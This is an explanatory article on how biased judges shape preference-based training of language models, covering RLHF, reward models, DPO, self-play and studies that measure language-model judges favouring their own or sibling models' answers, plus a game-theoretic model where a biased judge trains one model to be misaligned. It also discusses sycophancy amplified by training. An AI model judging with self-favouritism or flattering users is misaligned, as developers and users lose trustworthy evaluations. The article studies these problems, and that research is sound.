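# How a biased judge changes preference-based training of AI models

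## How a judge's preferences train a model

Preference-based training shapes an AI model by comparing its answers. A judge picks the better of two answers to the same request, and a training program then adjusts the model to make answers like the winner more likely. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people do the judging. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces RLHF to two 2011 papers that introduced the idea independently. The approach was attractive because for many tasks nobody can write a formula that measures success, and systems that optimise a badly written formula often score well without doing the job. Picking the better of two attempts is much easier than writing a formula, and a person can do it without being able to produce either attempt.

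The standard method for language models dates from 2022, when OpenAI used it for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a model to answer questions by imitating good examples, then collect verdicts on pairs of answers, and finally train the model further to give the kind of answers the judge preferred. This is now one of several stages of training. Where a program can check the answer, such as a sum or a piece of code, developers increasingly train on the result of that check. Verdicts still matter for tone, helpfulness and the many other qualities that a program can't check.

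The judge gives the verdicts and can be a person, a language model, or a smaller model trained to predict what people would choose. The policy is the model in training, viewed as a probability distribution that gives each possible answer to a prompt some chance of appearing.

### From a verdict to an update

Lambert uses the example prompt "How can I improve my sleep quality?" One answer is a single sentence about regular bedtimes, caffeine and a dark bedroom. The other has headings, a numbered list for tonight, a list of daily habits and a closing rule of thumb. If the judge picks the long one, the prompt, the winner and the loser are added to the training data as one record. Customers who tune Google's Gemini models supply the same three items, according to Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*. Training then updates the model's internal numbers slightly, making the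 winner more probable and the loser less so. The record doesn't include the judge's reason, so the update is the same whether the judge liked the advice or only the headings.

To learn from many such records, developers need a rule that connects verdicts to quality. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every answer a score $r$ and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between the two scores:

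$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the long answer scores 2 and the short one scores 1, the long answer wins 73% of the time. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 0 gives 50%. The gap equals the log-odds of winning, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the win probability, so a 73% chance of winning corresponds to log-odds of 1. Advantages add together on this scale.

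Developers fit a reward model to the verdicts so that it can give any answer such a score. It is normally a language model with an extra output that produces a single number. During fitting, developers penalise it by $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability it gave to the judge's actual verdict. If it scores the judge's preferred answer 1 point above the other, the penalty is 0.31, and if it scores that answer 1 point below, the penalty is 1.31. Once fitted, the reward model replaces the judge for the rest of training, scoring new answers that no person has read.

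The scores are only a stand-in for quality, and a policy that chases them without restraint can drift into strange territory. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the starting model. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) The policy maximises its average reward minus β times this divergence, and the best solution has an exact form:

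$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$. Suppose the starting model gives the short and the long answer equal probability, and the long one scores one point higher. With β = 1 the trained model produces the long answer 73% of the time, and with β = 0.5 it does so 88% of the time. With β = 0.1 the figure passes 99.99%. So a small β means strong optimisation, and under strong optimisation a modest edge in score becomes near certainty. (Notation varies: Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write β for the reciprocal, so that their large β is a small one here.)

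Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. It raises each winner's probability, relative to the starting model, by more than the loser's. The policy's own probabilities supply the reward, which is β times the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one.

### Where the answers and the verdicts come from

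In the simplest arrangement, an outside judge assesses the policy's answers by a standard that stays the same while the policy changes. The judge can be people, another language model or a frozen reward model. An answer that a frozen reward model scores 2 at the start of training still scores 2 at the end.

In self-play, the policy competes against a version of itself. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) sets this up as a game and replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers together and returns the probability that a person would prefer one to the other. The current policy writes one answer and its opponent writes the other. The policy's reward is the probability that its answer is preferred. The opponent may be a blend of the current policy and the starting model, or an average of past versions. Even if the judge stays fixed,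 the reward for a given answer changes as the opponent's answers change.

A model can also judge itself. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes "self-rewarding" models, which improve their own feedback round by round. Lambert describes how the company Cursor, when training its programming model Composer 2.5, had the model review its own attempts against a list of common bugs. When the model found a bug, it inserted a hint into the text, and training then moved the model towards what it would have written after seeing the hint. When a model judges itself, each update to the policy may also change the judge. Developers can combine this with self-play, in which case both the opponent and the judging standard change during training.

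### Who judges in practice

People still provide some of the preferences used in training. Anthropic's system card for its 2026 model Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's paid crowd workers, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the training material. Neither document gives the share of verdicts that comes from people.

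Language models probably supply far more verdicts than people do, if only because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while one from a strong language model costs less than a cent. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, an early and influential use of model verdicts, a language model reads two answers together with a written principle, such as that the answer should be truthful, and chooses the answer that fits it better. Some developers send the difficult comparisons to people and the bulk to a model. Lambert reports that companies still treat their human data as a serious commercial advantage, though he knows of no study that has settled how much of it a developer needs.

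Since about 2025, it has also become common to use written rubrics, which are checklists for a single prompt. Lambert gives a ten-item example for a prompt that asks a museum curator to suggest five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. Some items are nearly mechanical to check, such as whether there are exactly five artefacts, while others are about engaging language or thoughtful selection. In *RubricArmor* (2026), a language model marks each item pass or fail and the reward is the share of passes, so eight passes out of ten give a reward of 0.8. Other systems give the items different weights. A rubric makes the judge's task narrower and easier to inspect, but a judge, usually a language model, still has to decide whether the language is engaging. Often a language model also writes the rubric.

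### Error and favouritism

Every judge makes mistakes, and the kind of mistake matters more than the number. A tennis line judge with the sun in her eyes will miscall some balls, but her errors are random and affect both players. Suppose a judge of answers accidentally reverses one verdict in ten. An answer that deserves to win 70% of its comparisons will then win 66%. It keeps a smaller lead, and with enough verdicts a developer can measure even a small lead reliably.

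Favouritism is a judge's systematic tendency to prefer one model or one kind of answer more than its quality warrants. On the log-odds scale, the judge adds a fixed amount to the quality gap between two answers. Suppose an answer is worse than its rival by 0.5, so that it should win 38% of the time. If favouritism adds 1, the total becomes +0.5 and the answer wins 62% of the time, so it counts as the better one. Collecting more verdicts from the same judge would only make the estimate of that 62% more precise.

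As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human verdicts as "high-noise and low-bias" and those of language models as "low-noise and high-bias". This is a relative comparison, and human verdicts can still be biased. *Lecture 8*, which accompanies the RLHF Book, notes that human preferences depend on context and framing and drift during labelling. If most labellers share a bias, hiring more of them will not cancel it out.

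A judge's favouritism can be behaviour-blind or behaviour-dependent. Behaviour-blind favouritism depends only on who performed or, in training, on which model wrote the answer. For example, a figure-skating judge might add half a point for every skater from his own country, and no skater can earn that half-point by skating differently. Behaviour-dependent favouritism varies with what the performer does, as when a teacher gives higher marks to essays that agree with her politics. A clever pupil will soon change the argument to get a higher mark.

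The teacher has a close counterpart in the training of language models. Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, the tendency of a model to affirm what the user believes even when the belief is false. A labeller who likes to see the user's view confirmed raises the score of any answer that agrees, by an amount that depends on the answer, not on its author. Self-preference, a language model's tendency to favour its own answers, is harder to classify. It is behaviour-blind if it depends on authorship alone, and behaviour-dependent if it depends on a style that another model could adopt.

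### Settling down and going round in circles

When a fixed judge gives each answer a fixed score, training moves the model toward higher-scoring answers. When two models compete for the judge's verdicts, or one model competes with copies of itself, the best answer depends on how the opponent answers, and training may never settle. An equilibrium is a state in which no model could win more often by changing only its own behaviour. It is stable if training returns to it after a small disturbance. At an unstable equilibrium, like that of a pencil balanced on its point, even a slight disturbance moves training away.

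Munos and colleagues construct a small example with three answers, which we can call short, thorough and chatty. A third of the people prefer thorough to short, a third prefer short to chatty, and a third prefer chatty to thorough. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs. If indifferent people choose at random, then across the whole population thorough beats short, short beats chatty, and chatty beats thorough, each two times in three. The population's preferences are circular, as in rock, paper, scissors, even though no individual's are.

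A policy that always moves to whatever beats its latest version will cycle endlessly from short answers to thorough ones to chatty ones and back to short. Giving each kind of answer a third of the time is an equilibrium. Every kind wins exactly half its comparisons against that mixture, so no change raises the win rate. If short answers become slightly too common, thorough ones start to win more than half their comparisons and spread. Their spread favours chatty answers, and the spread of chatty answers then favours short ones. Whether these swings die out, repeat at the same size or grow depends on the update rule. One standard description is replicator dynamics, equations in which a behaviour spreads in proportion to how much better than average it scores.

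A reward model cannot represent the circle, since no three numbers can each be larger than the next all the way round. If the groups are slightly unequal, say 30, 35 and 35 people in a hundred in the order above, short answers get a slightly higher fitted score than the others, and a policy that maximises those scores without a KL penalty gives only short answers. The equilibrium changes only slightly, to 35% short, 35% thorough and 30% chatty. Munos and colleagues think the mixture reflects a divided population better. That seems right for the population as a whole, though an individual user may not like a model that changes its manner at random.

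With many older methods for finding the equilibrium of such games, the latest policy keeps cycling and only the average over all past versions converges, so a developer would have to store every version of a very large model. In their algorithm, Nash-MD, the policy plays against a blend of itself and the starting model. They prove that the latest version then converges to the equilibrium of the game with a KL penalty included. The proof covers only policies simple enough to write out as a table of probabilities, which excludes large language models.

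## How far judges favour particular models

A language model that ranks its own answers first may have written the best ones. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above the rival answer in 99.4% of comparisons. The other seven judges also ranked its answers best on average, so the 99.4% figure does not by itself show heavy favouritism.

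A judge can also choose its own answers slightly less often than unrelated judges choose them. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) paired a large Qwen model from Alibaba with a large Llama model from Meta. As judge, the Qwen model chose its own answers 52.3% of the time, while a panel of three unrelated models chose them 54.5% of the time.

MT-Bench, the 2023 benchmark that helped make language-model judges popular, came with a warning about "self-enhancement" bias, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models could recognise their own news summaries and favoured them. But as Chen and colleagues point out, measures from that period relied on how often a judge picked its own output, so a judge could appear biased when its answers were simply better.

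### Controlling for quality

The usual remedy is to compare the judge's verdicts with those of a panel of other models. Chen and colleagues used a panel of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and tested models from other families. Two models answered 500 prompts from AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday instructions, and each then judged both sets of answers. The judge saw every pair in both orders, to cancel out any preference for the answer shown first. They measured favouritism as the judge's win rate for its own answers minus the panel's win rate for the same answers. To check the panel, human annotators compared two Llama models on 100 prompts. The annotators preferred the larger model 63% of the time and the panel preferred it 66% of the time, but they agreed with each other on only 74 of the prompts.

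A panel of models can only show how far a judge departs from the other models' judgements. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) also rely on a consensus of judges in *UDA*, and they concede that if most judges favour long answers, the consensus will too. When one model has knowledge that the others lack, it will write the correct answer and be the only judge to recognise it, and the panel will count its preference for that answer as bias. Ansari and colleagues can't yet rule this out, because their physicians had not finished reviewing the answers.

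*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, measures how much more a judge prefers a model than human labellers do. It then subtracts the same excess for six control judges, which removes preferences that language models share. After this subtraction, GPT-4o-mini still favoured its own answers by 10.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 11.5).

A comparison with people is harder to interpret without control judges. The research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also reports that models preferred their own output to better human work. This is a clear failure of judgment, but it could come from a preference for machine-written text in general rather than for their own. Ansari and colleagues cite a 2026 study of clinical answers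 in which judges favoured AI text over human text, largely because of its length and wording.

Researchers can measure favouritism without a panel when tasks have checkable answers, as in mathematics. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues did this in 2025 and found that stronger models favoured their own answers more, but that much of the preference reflected better answers, according to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Checkable tasks give the cleanest measurement of favouritism, but they reveal little about tone or helpfulness, the qualities developers most need a judge for.

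### Converting win rates to log-odds

Percentage points are awkward for comparing judges, because a point means more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. The log-odds scale avoids this. Chen and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, with the judge's favouritism $b$ added to the quality gap between its own answer and its rival. For an impartial panel $b$ is zero, so the panel's log-odds give the quality gap. Subtracting them from the judge's log-odds leaves the favouritism:

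$$b = \ln\frac{p_{\text{judge}}}{1-p_{\text{judge}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{panel}}}{1-p_{\text{panel}}}$$

Suppose a judge picks its own answer 65% of the time and an impartial panel picks the judge's answer 58% of the time. The judge's favouritism is the difference in log-odds, 0.619 − 0.323, or about 0.30. This judge would pick its own answer 57% of the time if both answers were equally good.

Two results from Chen and colleagues show why converting to log-odds matters. A reasoning model built on Qwen chose its own answers 53.8% of the time, while the panel chose them 49.0% of the time. A Llama model, facing a much stronger rival, chose its own answers 12.4% of the time, while the panel chose them 7.6% of the time. Both gaps are 4.8 percentage points, but in log-odds the first is 0.19 and the second is 0.54, almost three times as large.

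The same conversion works for Ansari and colleagues' medical rankings. In a list of eight, an answer loses to one more of its seven rivals for each place it drops, so a difference in average rank can be converted into a difference in win rate. The last two columns below are calculated from their published figures.

| Judge | Own answer beats a rival, by its own ranking | Same, by the other seven judges' rankings | Favouritism (log-odds) |
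|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 85.5% | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 47.5% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 62.0% | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 56.0% | 0.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 19.8% | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 47.1% | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 50.5% | 0.4 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 14.2% | 0.3 |

Ansari and colleagues found that a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher, on average, than the other judges did. Opus 5 came only fourth by this measure, at 0.97 places, but the other judges already ranked its answers about second, so it could raise them by barely one place. On the log-odds scale, Opus 5 comes first. That log-odds figure is sensitive to small changes, though, and it would fall to 2.3 if Opus 5 had preferred its own answer 98.4% of the time instead of 99.4%.

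A favouritism of 2.2 is very large. With it, an answer that deserves to win one comparison in ten would win half of them. Some of it is an artefact of the panel, because each outside judge also raises its own answer and so pushes the others down. If all eight judges were equally biased, the measured average of 1.22 places would be a seventh too high, and the true average would be about 1.07.

Averaging over many prompts distorts the conversion in the other direction, so log-odds calculated from overall win rates will usually be too low where quality varies a lot between prompts. For example, a judge with a favouritism of 0.30 might write much better answers than its rival on half the prompts (a gap of +2) and much worse ones on the rest (−2). A panel would then pick the judge's answers 50% of the time and the judge would pick them 53% of the time, a difference that converts to a favouritism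 of only 0.13.

### How much judges differ

Judges differ from one another by more than the size of any typical bias. Zhang and colleagues had ten models judge one another on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests, and calculated ratings with the Elo method used in chess. GLM-4-Flash, a small model from the Chinese company Zhipu, rated itself 90% above the average rating it got from the other judges, while GPT-4o rated itself 38% below its average from the others. On the team's own prompts the range was narrower, from −21% to +56%. These percentages can't be converted to log-odds, because only differences between Elo ratings are meaningful, and a percentage of a rating depends on the scale's arbitrary starting point.

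Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to hold quality constant by comparing only answers that were about equally good. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave scores out of ten to 20 models' answers to 100 AlpacaEval prompts, and the team kept pairs whose scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against others, seeing each pair in both orders, and a win counted only if the model chose its own answer both times. The team subtracted a baseline from each judge's win rate, which was how often the judge chose a designated answer both times when other models had written both answers.

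LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a difference of 30.7 percentage points. At the other end, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%. Eight of the models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral.

Yang and colleagues' definition of the baseline doesn't support their claim that it also removes a judge's general tastes, for instance in length or style. Each pair is counted twice, once with each answer as the designated one, so the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge gives a consistent verdict. A judge that likes long answers and writes them would still appear to favour itself. "Equal quality" is also a loose standard here, because the two scoring models differed by more than 0.25 on about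 half of the answers.

A company's brand does not predict the result either. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), which tests the handling of customer complaints, GPT-5 showed the weakest self-preference of four judges. But in the medical study, the two GPT-5.6 models moved their own answers up by more places than any other judge did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked itself down in Yang and colleagues' test, while Claude Sonnet 5 mildly favoured itself in the medical one. The versions, tasks and measures all differ, so a developer would have to test its chosen judge on the task in question.

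### Unreliable judges and contrary results

Random error can look like favouritism. It pulls every win rate towards 50%, so a weak model that judges badly will seem to overrate its own answers, and a strong one will seem to underrate them. For example, if a model's answers should win only 8.3% of the time but it judges at random, it will give itself a win rate of 50%, which is 41.7 points too high even though it has no bias towards its own answers.

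Chen and colleagues measured the same excess for the smallest Qwen model they tested, with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), when it judged itself against a 70-billion-parameter Llama. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen the excess was 2.1 points. They conclude that larger models are less biased, and suggest that this may be because larger models are better at judging. Much of the difference probably comes from errors in judging rather than favouritism. Even the Llama model's 12.4% against 7.6% could arise without favouritism, since randomly reversing about 6% of its verdicts would produce the same gap. Chae and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis in which Roytburg and colleagues attribute roughly 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty about quality.

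Random error in a judge's rankings would move a model's win rate towards 50%, so it can't explain every case. GPT-5.6 Terra's answers won 62% of comparisons by the other judges' rankings and 94% by its own, whereas random error would have lowered the 62%. The same holds for Claude Opus 5, and GPT-5.6 Sol's win rate rose from 47.5% to 89.5%, far past 50%. Random error remains a plausible explanation for the two Qwen models in the medical study, because their answers mostly lose and it would raise their win rates.

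The most careful contrary evidence comes from Chae and colleagues, who removed model-written prose from the comparison. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences. All ten then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. Each model had its own selection habits, and a simple classifier could identify the right model half the time, compared with one time in ten by chance.

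Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges also scored its selections highly. The average self-preference was 0.18 points after the team adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge. It fell to 0.003 when the team also dropped two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave almost everything one of two adjacent scores.

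A second analysis kept all ten judges and let the effect differ between them. It also showed no significant self-preference on average, but the estimated spread between judges was large, at 0.41 to 0.63 points. Some judges may therefore favour themselves while others do the reverse, much as Yang and colleagues found. The experiment also involved picking sentences from a list rather than writing an answer, so if favouritism works mainly through wording, the experiment would miss it.

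GPT-4o has favoured other models over itself in more than one study. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025), models played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. GPT-4o then judged whether three models' reasoning, including its own, matched their actions and assigned beliefs. Compared with human annotators, it made fewer errors in its own favour than in favour of either other model. This is weak evidence, with only 54 samples per model. The annotators also rated GPT-4o's reasoning highest, so the judge may have had fewer faulty outputs to approve by mistake. Still, the result is in the same direction as Zhang and colleagues' −38%.

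### What an author label does

In most of these experiments the judge wasn't told the source of what it was scoring. Chae and colleagues tested the effect of adding a source label. They matched selections that a judge had scored almost equally, then presented each one twice, once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", so half of the labels were false. Selections scored 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale when labelled as the judge's own, while the true source made no detectable difference (0.02 points).

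All ten judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own than to work labelled as someone else's. Six raised their scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores under the "own" label, GPT-5.5 only lowered them under the "other" label, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered them under both, but more under "other". In a follow-up with 90 research proposals, the "own" label added 0.20 points to the overall score on a ten-point scale but reduced the score for feasibility by 0.12.

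By contrast, when Ansari and colleagues put the real model names on 200 sets of medical answers, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Differences between the experiments may explain this. "Your own selection" states the relationship outright, whereas a name helps only if the judge knows that the name is its own. Names also carry reputations. Chae and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Saraf and colleagues in which the label "Claude" raised scores from all three commercial judges and "Gemini" lowered them. Chae and colleagues' judges also scored one item at a time, whereas the medical judges ranked eight answers together.

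A developer can easily leave names out of a judging prompt, and should probably also leave out any hint that the judge is reviewing its own work. But hiding the names won't remove self-preference, since the medical judges favoured themselves slightly more when names were absent.

### Favouring relatives

Judges also favour models related to them. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, all four judges gave their largest advantage to their own model family. In *PRIMEAPE*, GPT-5 favoured answers by GPT-4o-mini, an older model from the same company, by 5.3 points, although it showed the opposite preference on one of the five criteria. The 5.3-point preference is about half as large as GPT-4o-mini's preference for its own answers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which covers judges that read images as well as text, reports a positive preference in nine of twelve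 pairings of different Qwen models.

The medical study gives the strongest evidence that judges favour models from their own family. Ansari and colleagues tested two models from each of four companies. On average, a company's two judges ranked their family's answers 1.27 places higher than the six outside judges did. The researchers caution that this average includes each judge's preference for its own answer, but the two preferences can be separated. Let $o$ be the number of places by which a judge raises its own answer, and $s$ the number by which it raises its sibling's, both relative to the six outside judges. The family average implies $(o+s)/2 = 1.27$. The earlier figure of 1.22 places compared a judge with all seven others, including the sibling, so $o - s/7 = 1.22$. Solving the two equations gives $o \approx 1.39$ and $s \approx 1.16$, so on average a judge favoured its sibling's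 answers more than four-fifths as much as its own.

Li, Sun and colleagues named a related problem "preference leakage" in 2025. Developers often train a small "student" model on a large model's answers, then use a large model to judge the student. If the judge is related to the model that wrote the answers, it may favour the student for habits the student picked up from them. Li and colleagues studied cases where the writer and judge were the same model, where one descended from the other, and where both belonged to one family. They found that judges favoured students trained on a related model's answers. To separate this bias from differences in quality, one can train two copies of the same small model, each on a different large model's answers, and have both large models judge the two students.

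Preference leakage is harder to spot than ordinary self-preference, because the judge and the student may come from different companies. It also complicates the use of panels, because an outside judge is impartial only if the candidate was not trained on that judge's output. The developers of many models don't publish enough about the training data for anyone to check this. Chen and colleagues tried to limit the risk by choosing panel members from different families than the models under test.

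### Proposed causes

Researchers have put forward several causes, and the experiments separate them only partly.

One possible explanation is self-recognition, where a judge rewards text because it recognises the writing as its own. Panickssery and colleagues found that models which were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more, but this is a correlation, and a distinctive style could produce both. Chae and colleagues provide stronger evidence that perceived authorship can affect a score, because they varied the authorship label while keeping the item the same. However, their prompts supplied the label. It is still unclear whether judges infer authorship from unlabelled text and score it differently as a result.

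Another possible explanation is familiarity. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, based on the probability the model assigns to it. Low perplexity means that the words are close to what the model would have written itself. Wataoka and colleagues reported in 2024 that judges rated low-perplexity answers more highly than human evaluators did. If familiarity is the cause, a judge would favour any model that writes in a similar way, even without knowing which model wrote the answer. Chae and colleagues argue that their blind experiment is evidence against familiarity, because a judge's own selections should have seemed familiar but had no advantage on average. However, all the selections drew on the same 200 sentences, so the experiment tested familiar choices of content rather than familiar wording, which may matter more.

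Style is easier to manipulate. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in one common style, and removed DeepSeek-V3 from the panel for that test. The excess preference of a small Llama model fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, and that of a larger one from 3.3 to 1.4. Rewriting also hides the author and changes the perplexity, so the result fits the two previous explanations as well. But it shows that much of the preference depended on phrasing, because the rewriting left the answers' content mostly unchanged.

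Length is one part of style. In *PRIMEAPE*, GPT-4o-mini preferred longer answers by 11.3 points more than people did, a little more than it preferred its own. But in the medical study, judges favoured themselves less on unusually long written answers and more on unusually long simulated consultations. Length affects the verdicts, but it doesn't explain self-preference in any simple way. Written criteria don't remove self-preference either. Ansari and colleagues measured it at an average of 1.26 places without a scoring rubric and 1.22 with one.

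Shared training data could explain both style and familiarity. When Chen and colleagues trained a Llama model and a Qwen model on the same conversations, the two favoured themselves by only 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 points for the versions that Meta and Alibaba had trained separately. The team also looked inside two Llama models and found that each gave its own answers more attention (the internal weight a model places on parts of its input) than the other model gave them. This may be part of the mechanism behind this self-preference, though it could equally be a side effect of familiarity.

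Which of the two kinds of favouritism a developer faces depends on the cause. The bonus for the words "your own selection" is behaviour-blind. But the results on rewriting, sibling models and shared training data suggest that most self-preference in unlabelled comparisons is behaviour-dependent, because it seems to come from ways of writing that other models can share.

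## A game between two models scored by one judge

When two models train on the verdicts of one judge, each verdict changes how both models answer next time. If the judge favours one model so strongly that the other loses however well it answers, the other may gain little by answering well. Mattsson (2025) represents this situation as a small game in *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment (Student Abstract)*, a two-page abstract from the AI conference AAAI. Mattsson concludes that a neutral judge trains both models to be aligned, while a strongly biased judge trains one of them to be misaligned.

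The game is simple enough to solve by hand. The solution matches the published result for a neutral judge but not for a biased one, because in the case the abstract describes, training keeps cycling and never settles.

### The payoffs

Two models answer the same prompt, and the judge picks the better answer. Each answer is either aligned (A), meaning it fits the intent behind the prompt and human values, or misaligned (M). A model's payoff is its chance of winning, so the two payoffs add to 1.

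If one answer is aligned and the other is not, the aligned one wins with probability 1−ε, where ε is the rate of errors such as clicking on the wrong answer. If both answers are aligned, or both misaligned, the judge has to choose on other grounds. In Mattsson's example, both answers to a maths question are correct, so the judge can't choose by correctness and may favour brevity or an authoritative tone. Model 1 wins with probability $a$ when both answers are aligned and with probability $c$ when both are misaligned. A judge that favours neither model has $a = c = 0.5$, and higher values favour model 1.

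In the table, the first entry in each cell is model 1's chance of winning and the second is model 2's.

| | Model 2 aligned | Model 2 misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| **Model 1 aligned** | $a$, $1-a$ | $1-ε$, $ε$ |
| **Model 1 misaligned** | $ε$, $1-ε$ | $c$, $1-c$ |

### From payoffs to training

Let $p$ be the share of model 1's answers that are aligned, and $q$ the same share for model 2. Mattsson describes training with replicator dynamics, which biologists developed to study natural selection. In the form that Bratus, Drozhzhin and Yakushkina (2026), in *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics*, derive, the growth rate of each kind of answer is its win rate minus the model's average. With only two kinds, the equations reduce to

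$$\dot p = p(1-p)\,G_1, \qquad \dot q = q(1-q)\,G_2$$

where the dot means rate of change. $G_1$ is model 1's gain from being aligned, which is the win rate of its aligned answers minus that of its misaligned ones, and $G_2$ is the same for model 2. If the gain is positive, aligned answers spread. The factor $p(1-p)$ makes change slow when almost all answers are of one kind, and a kind of answer that has disappeared completely can't come back.

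The gains follow from the payoff table. Against an aligned rival, model 1 wins with probability $a$ if it is aligned and ε if it is not, a gain of $a-ε$. Against a misaligned rival, the two probabilities are $1-ε$ and $c$. Model 1 meets an aligned rival a fraction $q$ of the time, so

$$G_1 = q(a-ε) + (1-q)(1-ε-c)$$

The same steps for model 2 give

$$G_2 = p(1-a-ε) + (1-p)(c-ε)$$

A neutral judge with an error rate of 10% has $a = c = 0.5$ and ε = 0.1. Both gains are 0.4, whatever the other model does, and both models become fully aligned. Going from 10% aligned answers to 90% takes 11 units of time. With an error rate of 30%, the gains are 0.2 and the same increase takes 22 units. Errors slow the increase but reverse it only if the judge is wrong more than half the time.

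These equations are an approximation. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026), a paper on training language models, uses the replicator equation because it is easy to solve, but states that ordinary training follows a different path. Ordinary gradient ascent, which adjusts a model's internal numbers in whatever direction raises the reward fastest, multiplies the gain by $p(1-p)$ a second time. Natural gradient ascent, a variant, gives the replicator equation exactly, according to *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026). In this game, the second factor slows training when $p$ is near 0 or 1, but the sign of the gain still determines which way each model moves.

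Some experimental evidence supports using equations of this type. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived a similar equation for GRPO, a common method that samples several answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In their equation, the direction of learning depends only on the share of correct answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. They then trained a Qwen model with three billion parameters to write Python code and deliberately corrupted its rewards. Accuracy rose when the difference was positive and fell when it was negative. The experiment involved one model and a pass-or-fail judge, so it supports using the equations to predict the direction of learning but doesn't test Mattsson's two-model game.

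### When being aligned pays

The game has four corners, in which each model is either entirely aligned or entirely misaligned. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) states that in a game between two populations, a state is stable exactly when each side would do strictly worse by changing alone. The payoff table therefore shows which corners are stable. We assume that ε is below 0.5.

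When both models are aligned, model 1 would lose by switching if $a$ is above ε, and model 2 would if $1-a$ is above ε. So (A,A) is stable when $a$ lies between ε and 1−ε. The value of $c$ doesn't affect this, since the judge never compares two misaligned answers when only one model switches. Whatever $c$ is, at least one model gains from alignment in every situation, and once that model is aligned, the other gains from alignment too. Training therefore reaches (A,A) from any mixed start.

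If $a$ is below ε, model 1 wins more often against an aligned rival by being misaligned, so (A,A) is no longer stable. At (M,A), where model 1 is misaligned and model 2 is aligned, model 2 wins with probability $1-ε$. It would win with probability $1-c$ if it became misaligned too. So (M,A) is stable if $c$ is above ε, and no corner is stable if $c$ is below ε. Values of $a$ above $1-ε$ give the same results with the models exchanged.

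| $a$ (both aligned) | $c$ (both misaligned) | Where training leads |
|---|---|---|
| between ε and 1−ε | any value | both aligned |
| below ε | above ε | model 1 misaligned, model 2 aligned |
| below ε | below ε | a cycle |
| above 1−ε | below 1−ε | model 1 aligned, model 2 misaligned |
| above 1−ε | above 1−ε | a cycle |

Training never settles with both models misaligned. In that state, model 1 would stay misaligned only if $c$ were above 1−ε, and model 2 only if $c$ were below ε, and these can't both be true.

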